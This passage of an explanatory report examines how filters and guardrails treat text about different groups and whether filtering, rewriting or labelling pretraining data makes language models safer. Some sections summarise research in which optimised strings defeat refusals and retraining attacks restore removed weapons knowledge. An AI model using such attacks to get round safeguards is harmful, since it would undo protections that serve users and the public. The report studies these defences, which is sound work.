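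The classifiers often flagged different sentences as harmful. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged about 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who swaps one toxicity classifier for another may therefore remove largely different text.

The quality filters were not a substitute for the harm filters either. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and a larger share of those the harm filters had flagged, either 90.5% (according to the published table) or 93.5% (according to the accompanying text). The preprint by Stranisci and Hardmeier contains the same mismatch, so it doesn't show which figure is right.

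### The audit of June 2026

Stranisci and other colleagues used single sentences from the same Common Crawl release in their later audit, described above, of four filters and three guardrails. They identified gender and region by linking names to Wikidata and by matching words such as nationalities. Their main comparison uses 72,659 sentences that, according to the paper, at least one filter had flagged.

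For five of the seven tools, the table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that the tool flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender. MD-Judge is the guardrail released with SALAD-Bench. The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe.

| Group mentioned | Shutterstock list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
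| Women | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The researchers call the pattern "epistemic erasure", meaning that filters delete marginalised people from what models can learn and guardrails then suppress them again. That description fits only if filters remove a larger share of the text about these groups than of other text, and much of the removed text is worth keeping.

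The percentages can't establish the first point, because they cover only sentences the filters had already flagged. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about Danes, 8 of them because of a word list, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about Swedes, 50 because of the same list. The list accounts for 80% of the flagged sentences about Danes and 50% of those about Swedes, yet it flagged only 0.8% of all the sentences about Danes and 5% of those about Swedes. Similarly, the 76.8% for transgender people shows that the Shutterstock list accounts for many of the flagged sentences about them, but not that filters flag such sentences unusually often.

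Even this reading doesn't quite fit the numbers. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the four rates for any group would total at least 100%. For cisgender people they total 77%, so some sentences in the table must have passed all four filters. The paper does not explain this. The rates clearly don't describe ordinary web text, though, since the same word list removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions in the earlier experiment.

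Results also vary more between filters than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, but Dolma's classifier and the Hatebase list flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Among the filters, only the Shutterstock list shows a large gap between women and men. That list consists mostly of sexual terms, so pornography is again probably part of the explanation.

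All three guardrails flagged women more often than men, transgender people more often than cisgender people, and Western Europeans less often than people from elsewhere. The researchers find this striking because the guardrails use different harm taxonomies and, they write, come from three continents. But MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard are both Chinese, although MD-Judge is built on a French model. The two Chinese guardrails agreed with each other far more than either did with Llama Guard.

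The guardrails also agreed much more with the Shutterstock list than with the other filters, which suggests they were often reacting to the same sexual text. Three tools that detect pornography will all flag a group that appears in a lot of it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of a shared prejudice, though the flags could still be right.

### The Central American figure

In the audit's most dramatic result, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America. Those sentences came from a set chosen largely because filters had flagged them, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly everything written about the region contains an obscenity. The paper doesn't report how many sentences were about Central America, only that each region in the main analysis had at least 50.

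The most likely explanation is pornography or sexual advertising that uses nationality as a label. The United Nations classification the researchers used puts Mexico in Central America, so "Mexican" may account for many of the matches. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of these sentences and HateBERT 0.4%, as one would expect if they were sexual rather than abusive. Eastern Asia, another region whose nationalities are common labels on pornographic sites, has the second-highest rate for the Shutterstock list. A few sites repeating the same advertisement could also produce hundreds of nearly identical sentences.

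Reading a few dozen of the sentences would probably settle whether the charge of erasure is fair. If they are pornography, removing them might help, since a model that learns about Mexican women mainly from such pages could pick up a demeaning stereotype. If they include news reports about sexual violence or articles about women's health, the charge is much stronger.

### What the annotators would have kept

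Stranisci and colleagues asked two people to judge whether 500 sentences were worth keeping. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails had flagged. One sentence they would have kept described a film's characters, including a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, explained how people examine warts.

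These percentages probably overstate how often the tools are wrong. The researchers included extra sentences on which the tools disagreed, and a sentence that only one tool flags is more likely to be a false positive than one that all of them flag. They also asked the annotators to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, rather than to judge whether it was toxic, and someone can find a sentence offensive but still want a model to learn from it. A high error rate is still plausible, because the manual check of mOSCAR found toxic content in perhaps 28% of removed documents.

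Both annotators were linguistics students on internships, and the researchers call the exercise a first pass. The two agreed on 85% of their verdicts, but they would have agreed on many by chance because both kept most sentences. Their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.46.

Their reasons also conflict. They marked an advertisement for women who perform on webcams for removal because it objectified sex workers, but chose to keep one for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. None of the four filters had flagged either advertisement, while all three guardrails had flagged both.

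## Groups and harms that the lists leave out

Stranisci and colleagues audited mentions of gender and regional origin partly because word lists exist for both. They left class, religion and political belief for future work because they had no comparable resources for them. They also excluded seven of the United Nations' seventeen world regions from their main analysis, because fewer than 50 sentences mentioned each one. Groups missing from the usual lists are therefore hard to study, and a filter can harm them without anybody noticing.

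Some of the missing groups are familiar, such as castes and the poor. Others exist only because an algorithm sorted people in a new way. Speakers of languages without an adequate classifier are also missing, as are animals, which discrimination law does not cover.

### People whom many lists do not name

Caste is the best-studied case. Few legal lists outside South Asia include it, and the Apertus filter, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard do not. Language models have still learned a good deal about it. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, took real profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com and varied the caste and income of the person described. They asked five families of models, including GPT, Gemini and the Indian BharatGPT, to rate each match from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste.

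On a ten-point scale, the models rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell with the distance between the two castes in the traditional hierarchy, with an additional penalty for Dalits, the people once called untouchable. Caste remained a dominant influence when the researchers varied income.

The prompt partly explains this result. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so a model that correctly predicts the reaction of many families has to rate such matches lower. The prediction does harm when a matchmaking service uses it to decide whom its customers see. A hate speech filter probably wouldn't help, because a model can learn the same preferences from matrimonial advertisements that insult nobody.

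*AMBEDKAR* (2025) used less leading prompts, giving models sentences with a word missing. In a sentence about "unclean" work, one model filled the gap with "Chamar", the name of a Dalit caste. DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins and underrepresented Chamars and Valmikis, another Dalit group.

*IndiCASA* (2025) scored mostly small models for stereotyped output about Indian society, with higher scores meaning more stereotyping. Google's Gemma-2 9B scored 27.3 for caste and 28.6 for social and economic status, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 scored 32.5 and 31.7. Most models scored lower for religion, which nearly every legal list names, but several scored above 30 for disability, which many lists also name. Legal recognition is evidently a poor guide to how much prejudice a model has learned.

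These studies measure what models produce, so they don't show whether a filter would recognise contempt for a caste on a web page. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it would. It found that existing moderation tools had trouble understanding context in underrepresented categories, although its conclusions concern gender and race more than caste. Naming caste in a policy may not be enough. Twitter's policy named it by 2022, but Naik and colleagues cite research by Kirasur and Jhaver on how upper-caste users promoted caste superiority while working around the site's rules.

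Poverty is missing from most of the safety taxonomies too. The Argentine dataset by Pérez and colleagues covers hatred of the poor and adds a category for physical appearance, which includes being fat or old. The researchers drew on the definition of discrimination in human rights treaties, which includes property and political opinion. Their eight categories omit religion, although the same treaties name it and the researchers mention Jews among the targets of hatred during the pandemic. The racism category could still cover abuse of Jews, but no category obviously covers abuse of evangelical Christians.

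Sex workers are harder to add to the lists because people disagree about what would protect them. The two annotators in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues marked 41 sentences to remove because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 to keep because sex workers should remain visible. China's training-data standard forbids discrimination by occupation, which could cover sex workers. But it also bans obscenity and pornography, so a Chinese filter would probably delete much of what they write about their work.

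Lists often only partly cover migrants and dialect speakers. A list that names nationality covers abuse of a Bolivian in Buenos Aires for being Bolivian, but it may not cover contempt for people who moved from a poor province to the capital unless it also names regional origin, as the Chinese list does. A list that names language may or may not cover dialects of the national language.

### Groups that only an algorithm can see

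The legal scholar Sandra Wachter (2022) reports in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that Dutch insurers have charged people more for living in flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, in the style of 4A. Lenders have also judged borrowers by how fast they scroll through a website. No legislature has listed the groups these practices create, and nobody knew that they mattered until a program found a correlation.

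Wachter distinguishes such cases from proxies, which stand in for a group the law already protects. Tech Policy Press' *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* gives postcodes and gaps in employment as examples. European law can treat the use of these proxies as indirect discrimination, which is when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Indirect discrimination doesn't cover residents of flats numbered 4A if they are no more likely than others to be women, disabled or from a minority.

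Her argument for protecting them anyway runs as follows:

1. Discrimination law exists so that people can pursue their own goals, with fair access to jobs, education, loans, housing and similar goods.
2. To do that, people need to be able to plan for the decisions that others will make about them. The criteria should therefore be stable, transparent, sensibly connected to the decision, and ethically acceptable.
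3. Criteria found by AI often fail this test. People may not know which group a program has put them in, or may get only a vague explanation. The criteria may change as the program learns. They may depend on things people can't control, such as eye movements, or match no concept that humans use.
4. People cannot deliberately leave a group under these conditions, so their membership is as fixed in practice as their age. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability".
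5. Losing a loan in this way damages the same interests as losing it through prejudice, even though no one involved thinks the group inferior.

Wachter concludes that the law should treat such groups as immutable in practice. She argues that companies should have to justify in advance why their data and inferences are acceptable, relevant and reliable, and that people should be able to challenge the results. She does not argue that every use of an immutable trait is wrong; airlines, for example, may reject pilots with poor eyesight.

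*Grounding Unlawful Discrimination* (Foran, 2022) gives an account of protected grounds that would exclude most of these groups. On this account, a ground must be a personal characteristic that is generally morally irrelevant and socially salient, meaning that widespread attitudes rank people by it. Flat numbers are morally irrelevant but not socially salient, because society doesn't look down on people for their flat number. The characteristic need not be immutable.

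Wachter accepts that algorithmic groups lack this salience, which is why she wants a new theory. The disagreement is about whether the wrong done to them is discrimination or arbitrary treatment. The second description seems to fit the flat numbers better. A woman in a sexist society may meet the same prejudice from her employer, her bank and her landlord, while someone penalised for scrolling slowly can try another lender, unless most lenders buy the same scoring program. Even in that case, Wachter's proposed remedy, a duty to justify inferences, would help anyone a program assessed badly, without the need to identify a group.

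Her theory is of little use to someone writing a harm taxonomy, because groups such as people who scroll slowly are not targets of hate speech. It applies better to the filter itself. An imitation of GPT-3's quality filter removed a third of the home inspectors' pages, and the inspectors did not know that it existed, what it measured or how to write a page that would pass. But the theory's first premise is not met, since people seldom lose a job or a loan because a page of theirs was left out of a training collection.

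### Languages and places without an adequate classifier

A complete list of groups does little good if the classifier doesn't work on the language of the text. The Apertus toxicity filter covers only nine of the 1,811 languages in its dataset. It doesn't wrongly remove harmless text in the other languages, but it also leaves abuse of their speakers in the training data when the abuse is written in those languages. English classifiers can also fail on local varieties of English.

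*LionGuard* (2024) describes a classifier that Singapore's government technology agency built for Singlish, which mixes English with words from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil. One post in the paper calls its targets "CECA dogs". CECA is a trade agreement between India and Singapore, and some Singaporeans use its initials as a slur for Indian migrants. LionGuard flagged the post as hateful, but OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective and Llama Guard missed it. LionGuard also caught a sexual remark full of local abbreviations that OpenAI's tool and Llama Guard missed, and a sneer at white people that Perspective missed.

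The paper also includes abusive posts that LionGuard missed and general tools caught. One called permanent residents, "especially Malaysians", leeches, and both OpenAI's tool and Llama Guard caught it. Another celebrated "one scum less in this world", and Perspective caught it. The posts that LionGuard missed were in nearly standard English, while those that only LionGuard caught depended on local vocabulary. Six chosen examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a local classifier works better alongside a general one than as a replacement for it. A developer who removed whatever either tool flagged would catch more abuse, but would also remove both tools' false positives.

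The successor, *LionGuard 2* (2025), has its own taxonomy, with headings for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and misconduct. Some headings have two levels. The researchers matched OpenAI's category for identity-based hatred to the first level of hate, and its category for hatred involving violence or serious harm to the second. A developer could therefore delete only the second level from pretraining data, much as many laws reserve criminal penalties for the worst speech. The local taxonomy has gaps too. The researchers found no equivalent for another tool's category of promoting extremist content.

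*Mod-Guide* (2026) goes further in letting the affected people supply the standard. The system gives feedback on speech that is insensitive to Indigenous ethnic and religious minorities. Its builders collected a body of text from those communities, and the program adds relevant passages from it to the prompt before a language model judges a post. The researchers chose this design because language models show promise at detecting explicit hatred in several languages but often have trouble with insults that depend on knowing a culture. A pretraining filter has to process billions of pages, and looking up passages for each one would take a lot of computation. A developer could instead use the method to label a few thousand examples and use them to train a classifier that needs less computation.

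### Animals

Discrimination law protects people, and the harm taxonomies mostly follow it. Some researchers argue that fairness tests for AI should also cover discrimination based on species (speciesism). *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements, such as a remark about loving a new pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified statements about fur as wrong more often (49%) than statements about meat (28%). In a separate writing task, models often rationalised harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals.

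The models' answers resemble common Western opinion, so the 34% is an error only for readers who share the researchers' view that animals deserve much more consideration. The tests also used models from 2025 and earlier. A filter that deleted everything the benchmark counts as speciesist would remove recipes, farming manuals and a large part of the world's literature.

Cruelty to animals is easier to handle as a category, and some developers already include it. BeaverTails, a 2023 set of labelled chatbot answers, has a category for animal abuse, which *LionGuard 2* matched to the more serious level of misconduct.

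The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, refers to animal welfare only through the phrase "non-human welfare". CSET notes that following the code is voluntary. The phrase appears in the safety chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, in a long list of examples that companies will draw on when they look for systemic risks from their most capable models. The code's glossary does not define it. Animal welfare is also absent from the four risks that the code specifies for every signatory: weapons such as chemical and nuclear arms, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company could therefore consider animals briefly, decide that the risk to them is not systemic, and leave its filters unchanged.

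### What happens when the list grows

Extending a blocklist to cover the missing human groups has a drawback. Each added group means more blocked words, and members of the group use many of those words themselves.

India's Supreme Court held in 2008 that calling someone a "Chamar" to insult them can be a crime. But Chamar is also the name of a caste, used in the official lists that entitle its members to reserved government jobs, and the Punjabi singer Ginni Mahi reclaimed the word in her song "Danger Chamar". If 2% of the web pages containing the word were abusive, a blocklist that included it would delete 49 other pages for every abusive one, including court judgments, histories of untouchability and the caste's own websites.

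The audit by Stranisci and colleagues contains a real case of the opposite choice. Among the pre-selected sentences described earlier, the Hatebase list flagged 3.5% of those about transgender people and 5.7% of those about cisgender people. The researchers attribute the difference to the list's lack of slurs against transgender people. The omission leaves some abuse in the training data, but it also keeps posts in which transgender people use those slurs about themselves.

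Classifiers have similar problems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites earlier tests in which Perspective performed poorly on reclaimed slurs and removed too much counterspeech and too much text from LGBTQIA+ communities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that blocklists can also remove language that LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health.

A developer can avoid part of this by adding the group to the written definition without adding its name or slurs to a blocklist. The definition can require an attack, so that mentioning a caste is not enough. This works only if the classifier was trained on both attacks and harmless mentions, and each new category needs its own examples. The Microsoft test set had only 43 pages that were toxic for hate and violence. Divided equally among the twenty protected characteristics in *AIR 2024*, they would come to about two pages each,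 too few to tell whether a classifier handles any of them properly. The developer would have to look for more abusive pages about each group and, just as importantly, for harmless pages by and about its members. Otherwise the classifier may learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse.

Better examples would not solve the problem for political opinion. One sentence in the audit accused the Democratic Party of using asylum as a guise to bring in foreigners and win votes. None of the four filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did, and an annotator objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. If political affiliation were added to the protected categories, there would be grounds for a filter to delete the sentence as an attack on Democrats, and adding migrants could create further grounds. These additions would protect people from hostility, but they would also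 remove opinions that voters hear in any American election.

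## Whether removing text makes a model less harmful

Every harm filter relies on the premise that a model trained without harmful text will do less harm. This seems plausible because a model learns by imitating its training text. Doing less harm can mean rarely producing abuse, or lacking the knowledge to help a poisoner, and experiments on hateful language and on dangerous knowledge have given quite different results.

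### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the main early tests in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, a small size even then. They took a version of C4 without its blocklist and removed every document that scored above a threshold on Perspective. They tried five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3, and the strictest removed 39% of the text.

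Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language when given prompts designed to elicit it. They were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples of that task. Average scores on question-answering tests, most of them unrelated to toxicity, fell by 2.7% at the strictest filtering threshold.

The filtered models had less text to learn from, which may explain part of the loss. But having less text can't explain the results when Longpre and colleagues instead removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Question answering improved by 1.7%, and the resulting models were the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset. Documents with high toxicity scores tended to be longer and better written than the rest. In the Pile, another collection the team used, books were the most toxic source, presumably because novels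 contain swearing, sex and violence.

Perspective scores determined which text was removed and were also the measure of toxicity in the models' output. The fall in toxicity is therefore a fall in what Perspective scores as toxic, most of which is rude rather than hateful by legal standards.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Few people now use a model straight after pretraining, so what usually matters is how toxic it is after post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter versions of Olmo, an openly published model, on C4 mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant as they raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25%, so a shortage of clean text cannot explain their results.

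They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. Another was preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about 13 demographic groups.

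| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, as the premise implies, but after each treatment it was less toxic. The 2.6 in the last row overstates the method's benefit, because strong steering also made that model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering had little effect on this ability.

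The researchers' explanation is geometric. A model represents concepts as directions in a space that has fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept *j*:

*E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i*

Here each *v* is a direction of length 1. *E* is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were highly entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, in which case steering away from toxicity would also disturb those concepts. In Olmo, simple classifiers applied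 to the model's internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately when the training text included 4chan.

With steering, toxicity was lowest in the model trained on 10% 4chan text and higher in models trained on more. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, adding strings of text optimised to defeat refusals. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 4chan text. That is a difference of 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

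The first row of the table matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove the later treatments. A developer who added 4chan to such a model's training data would give those users a more toxic starting point. For a company that keeps its model on its own servers, the other rows matter more, and they are evidence against deleting all toxic text.

### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also rewrite a harmful page. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, using classifiers based on labels from an OpenAI model. They used a version of Meta's Llama to rewrite text that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the dangers. They turned text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, which they then turned into moral lessons.

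The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and gave them all ordinary safety training. They trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can erode a model's refusals. They then tested the models on harmful requests from four standard test sets, which mix harassment with hacking, weapons and other crimes.

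| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All scores, no safety measures | 38.8% |
| Only text scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 23.0% |

Deletion alone made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Their paper reports 23.0% for the last mixture in a chart and 20.0% in the body text, but both figures are well below the result for unfiltered text.

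Before the mathematics training, the gap was small. The model pretrained without safety measures complied with 1.6% of the requests, and the one pretrained with the full mixture complied with 0.7%. The pretraining data mattered mainly after the later safeguards had been weakened.

Rewriting also has drawbacks. One of the team's examples starts with the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which describes such postcards as popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. Its published opening leaves out Duluth and the souvenir trade, and describes people hanging from trees, although the Duluth mob used a lamp post. The parent attributes lynching to racism and "a lack of understanding". A model trained on this version would learn to disapprove of lynching, but it would learn less about what happened, and some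 of what it learned would be wrong.

Five of the same researchers later studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, this time on 600 billion tokens each. One model was given the rewritten text and refusals from the start. The others began with only safe text, and the team added the rewritten text and refusals after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe when tested straight after pretraining. Starting after 20% or 60% produced the safest models at that stage, and the 20% model's safety held up best after the mathematics training.

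The best time to start changed when the team also put warning tags in unsafe passages and made the model avoid continuations likely to produce a tag. Starting at the beginning then usually worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tags meant. Models that started earlier also trained on more rewritten text in total, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity, although more rewritten text did not consistently make a model safer.

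Deleting text may reduce a model's general knowledge. In the same study, the model trained only on safe text correctly answered 6.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while the one whose training included rewritten text from the start correctly answered 12.7%. Both scores are low because the models are small.

### Removing knowledge about weapons

When developers filter out text about weapons, they want the model to lack that knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to achieve this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They scored documents with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch with and without the filter. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so that both models were trained on the same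 number of documents.

On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons, the filter reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the model's 8.7 points above chance, which Anthropic reports as a 33% reduction. The result is modest because the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge. The filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose.

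The team tried six ways of classifying documents, and the most accurate in a preliminary test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm in its prompt. It had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But when the team used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the weapons test than an unfiltered model. The preliminary test had used documents written by language models, which may differ from real web pages. Chen and colleagues suggest that labelled examples captured the harm better than a simple prompt did, which would mean that even a weapons filter depends on somebody's choice of examples.

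In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such ignorance lasts. They removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter deleted any document containing at least two words from a list of technical terms, or 8.4% of the main collection. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

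The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the subject that had been removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by existing post-training methods. This is the best evidence for filtering the pretraining data of open-weight models.

However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A model that can search the web may therefore find information that its developer filtered out. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

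### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole news report about a hydroponic farm, even if only one sentence mentions a dangerous microbe. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to know much about weapons, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

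The experiment tested two methods of filtering individual words. In the first, the model could read the medical words but did not learn to predict them. In the second, a blank marker replaced those words, so the model never saw them. Both methods removed as much of the model's medical ability as document filtering did, and did less damage to its ability in biology.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the blank-marker method predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. One answer about bone cysts broke down into repetitions of the word "bacteria".

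These models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the model trained with blank markers refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. This seems to contradict the finding that models need to read toxic text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to the kind of text removed. A model without medical training can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, including questions with words such as "catheter". Toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless text, so the model can't rely on unfamiliarity to recognise it.

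If they are right, a model trained with a token filter that removed slurs could still write a polite essay claiming that a caste is unclean. It might also be less able to tell whether a slur in a user's message was an attack, a quotation or a joke between friends.

### What a model can work out for itself

A model may also deduce something dangerous from harmless text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented facts about drugs and their effects. They counted "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, because a patient may need to know about side effects, but "heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful, because it answers a poisoner's question.

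Removing every statement of the second kind did not prevent harmful answers. When supplied with the first word of the answer, the model gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of the time after further harmless training. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings did worse than deleting them, with 43.0% and 62.0% on the same two tests. In *Safety Pretraining*, adding rewritten text had made models safer. The results probably differ because a good rewrite changes a text's attitude but keeps its facts. Developers want that for a page about lynching, but a reader can still learn which poison to use from a warning that names it.

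Li, Tang and colleagues got better results by leaving the remaining text unchanged and inserting a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each short passage. This cut the two figures to 7.6% and 2.2% with no loss of accuracy on safe questions. It also made a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text more resistant to attack. Labelling, like filtering, requires someone to define harm. For the web text, the verdicts came from the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so the model also learned Alibaba's idea of what is unsafe.

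### When computing power is plentiful

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* questions filtering in general. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five common filters to it, and trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. Filtering helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, but models with 330 million or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Large models even improved when the researchers added documents with randomly shuffled words.

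The researchers estimate that training on their full pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10<sup>30</sup> calculations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs of the time, so for now even the biggest developers have reason to filter for quality.

The five filters selected for English, common words, low repetition and general quality, and none targeted toxicity or dangerous knowledge. The study mainly measured how well a model predicted text from three fairly clean collections. It did not examine whether the models wrote abuse or helped with crimes, and it included no post-training. A model that predicts all text better may also predict racist text better, so the results don't show that unfiltered training is safe.

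If a large model can learn something from almost any page, a harm filter loses some useful text each time it removes a harmless page, and developers can't assume that deleting a doubtful page will improve the model regardless of whether the page is harmful.

The researchers expect false statements to remain harmful at any scale if they look like reliable ones, as when a page names Copenhagen as the capital of France. They searched for pages that contradicted the answers to exam questions and found few. Questions on world religions had an average of 5.9 supporting documents each and no contradicting ones. But propaganda is seldom about exam facts. False claims about the crime rate of an ethnic group may be much more common, and the study did not look for them.

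### Why weapons filters and speech filters differ

A developer who removes instructions for making nerve gas can point to an international consensus. More than 180 states, including rivals such as the United States, China and Russia, have joined each of the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation.

Those treaties restrict weapons rather than texts, so they do not determine which pages to delete. Whether the biological weapons treaty prohibits something depends largely on its purpose, and the treaty also calls for states to share biological knowledge for peaceful uses. Anthropic's team therefore had to write its own definition, and O'Brien's team took its keywords from documents that other researchers had collected. Filtering mistakes can leave a model without virology that doctors need. Rathi and Radford accept that knowledge with both good and bad uses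 is hard to filter correctly, and suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users an unfiltered one.

Hate speech also has a treaty, the ICCPR, which more than 170 states have joined. But those states disagree far more about what counts as incitement to hatred than about whether anyone should have nerve gas. A leaflet that mocks a prophet can be legal in one member state and criminal in another.

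The two kinds of filter also remove different things. A model can't help make a weapon if it lacks enough of the many specific facts required, but it can express contempt in ordinary words with very little knowledge. A developer who wants a model that is not hateful still wants it to understand hateful language, so that it can help a moderator, explain a slur to a worried parent or refuse to write propaganda.

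A filter might delete a survivor's account of the Rwandan genocide because it quotes the radio broadcasts that called Tutsi "cockroaches". The filter is meant to remove only the attitude behind the insult, which a model could still learn from many other pages. Deleting the account also removes an example of how ordinary words become incitement, along with the survivor's testimony, which may appear nowhere else.

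## What standard a filter should follow

A court applying a speech law judges the act of publishing particular words to a particular audience at a particular time, whereas a pretraining filter determines whether a document joins billions of others in a model's training data. Anyone who wants filters to follow speech law has to explain why a rule about publishing should also apply to choosing training data.

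### Publishing a text and learning from it

The simplest explanation is that a model should not learn from what people may not publish. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The law forbids people to publish certain texts because those texts do harm.
2. A model that learns from such a text becomes more likely to write something similar.
3. What a model writes can do the same harm as what a person writes.
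4. Deleting the text before training prevents that harm at a reasonable cost.

The premise about the law holds for bans on incitement but fails for some other speech laws, such as Russia's ban on leaflets that defend same-sex love. It also implies that the words themselves are illegal, but a sentence that is criminal on a banner can be lawful in a court judgment.

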